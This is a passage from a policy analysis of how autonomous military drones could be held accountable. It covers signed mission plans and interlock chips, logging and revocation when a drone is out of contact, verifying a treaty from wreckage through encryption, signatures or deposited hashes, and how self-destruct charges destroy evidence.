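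Each check would record the system's identity, the version of the rule, the result, the time and a digest of the data involved. An optional recorder would encrypt and store the data itself, which could be decrypted only on terms agreed beforehand. Blycha and colleagues compare this with civil aviation, where investigators may use cockpit voice recordings but others generally may do so only if an authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm.

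Part of this works without a communications link. In the paper's fictional exercise, a search and rescue drone in the mountains carries four rules on its chip and applies them while out of contact. A weapon could enforce limits on area, time and target type in the same way, and its authority would expire when it reached those limits. The record of who approved the mission would already be safe at headquarters.

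Other parts of the proposal need contact. An order revoking a drone's authority takes effect only when it reaches the drone. If a drone out of contact refers a question to a person, nobody can answer it. The proposal also lets an army require that a commander and a legal officer each approve certain attacks separately. A drone out of contact could not carry out those attacks unless both could approve them before launch. That may be the right result, but it would rule out the missions for which armies want such drones.

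The drone in the exercise transfers its records when it reconnects. A one-way attack drone with no link never reconnects, so the official record of its mission would end at launch unless someone recovered its recorder.

The proposal is to revoke a captured drone's credential and send the revocation to every system that holds a credential derived from it. The chip is supposed to prevent the enemy from copying the credential. Somebody has to notice the capture first, and, as with removing a drone from an encrypted group, the message will not reach other drones that are out of contact. Revocation also does not protect the model stored on the drone or recover its log.

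An army could also reserve access to the recorder for itself. Two companies that sign a contract can negotiate the terms for opening a recorder, but an army writes its mission plan alone, and the people in the search area have no say in it. An independent registry would help only if an outside investigator had a legal right to use it.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal still needs a full analysis of possible attacks, including the chance that the interlock itself forges or suppresses records. Simulations comparing the proposal with existing controls are under way but have not yet produced results. The proposal leaves judgements about distinction and proportionality to the commander and legal officer. For a drone out of contact, the most useful part is the signed and versioned mission plan, which an army could adopt without the rest.

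### Verifying a treaty from wreckage

A treaty might permit last-mile autonomy but ban drones that choose their own targets. Because permitted and banned drones may differ only in their software, counting or photographing them would not reveal a violation. Inspecting the software before a flight might not be enough either. Hindustan Times reports that the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American combat jet, has switched between two companies' autonomy software mid-flight.

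According to Hindustan Times, neither the Missile Technology Control Regime nor the Wassenaar Arrangement, two major international export-control regimes, covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it. Export licences under those regimes would therefore not show who had obtained the software.

Wreckage is much less informative if nobody can read the software. *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes only "potential" AI capabilities in a downed drone. The drone's computer could have supported target recognition and guidance in the last part of the attack, but its presence does not show that the drone used either. A missing antenna is better evidence that nobody was in control, but it does not show that the software chose the target. Inspectors could therefore check compliance with a rule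 requiring a radio link more easily than with a rule against software choosing targets, although a state could fit an antenna and leave it unconnected.

Encryption would remove most of the remaining evidence, and the publicity about Zaporizhzhia gives developers a reason to use it. A state that complied with the treaty would also encrypt its drones, to protect its models and keys, so encrypted wreckage would not prove that a state was hiding a violation. Over time, the readable wrecks would come mostly from careless or poorly equipped forces, which would distort the picture of who was breaking the rules.

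Digital signatures cause less conflict between secrecy and verification. If a manufacturer signs its software but does not encrypt it, anyone who finds the drone can read the software, and anyone who knows the manufacturer's public key can confirm that the finder did not plant it. This check would be valuable because the attacked side usually holds the wreckage and has an interest in the result. But leaving the software unencrypted would not satisfy an army that wants to keep its model secret.

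Parties to a treaty could instead deposit cryptographic hashes of their approved software with an international laboratory. After a disputed strike, the laboratory would receive the wreck, and the accused state would supply the decryption key. Specialists could then examine the software in private and publish only whether it matched a deposited version and whether it could select targets. They would also need the mission settings, since the same software may be able to follow a target chosen by an operator or search for its own.

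The accused state could refuse to supply the key. The treaty could allow other parties to treat a refusal as evidence of a violation, which would pressure the state but would not establish what the drone did. Giving the laboratory its own copies of the keys would solve this, but spies could then steal the secrets of many armies from one place. States that refuse to publish their weapon reviews are unlikely to accept that risk.

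### Self-destruction and evidence

A self-destruct charge protects all the secrets on a drone at once, but it also destroys an encrypted log that the enemy could not have read. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drones come down without exploding. If self-destruction works nine times in ten, it destroys 45 of them and leaves five intact. That removes 90% of the evidence along with 90% of the unexploded drones, which benefits people living nearby as long as the 45 do not explode above their homes.

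The five remaining drones may be especially dangerous, because the mechanism that failed once might still go off. Disposal teams may have to blow them up where they lie, which would destroy the evidence. Investigators who want a drone's computer must either risk opening the drone or wait for someone else to make it safe.

It would be better to separate these functions in a drone that misses its target. The drone could make its fuse safe, erase its communication keys and the key to its model, and leave the encrypted log intact. The enemy would get an airframe and an unreadable file, but a later inquiry could still open the log with the owner's help. Erasing the model's key removes direct evidence of which model was on board, though the signed record from before launch can partly replace that evidence. The explosive would still need clearing, and many cheap drones cannot reliably make their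 fuses safe.

None of this preserves the log of a drone that explodes where it should not. Airliners carry their recorders in armoured cases that weigh several kilograms, which is more than many small drones can lift. If such a drone had no link, investigators would normally have to rely on the record made before launch, fragments of the drone and any footage from cameras on the ground.

Protocol V to the CCW, a 2003 agreement on explosive remnants of war that Russia, Ukraine and the United States have all joined, is a precedent for requiring armies to keep such records. Parties must record their use of explosive weapons as far as practicable. They must also share information that helps others clear what is left, subject to their "legitimate security interests". States could add the software version and authorisation limits to these records with a few extra lines per flight, but the security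 exception would let them withhold the information from victims.
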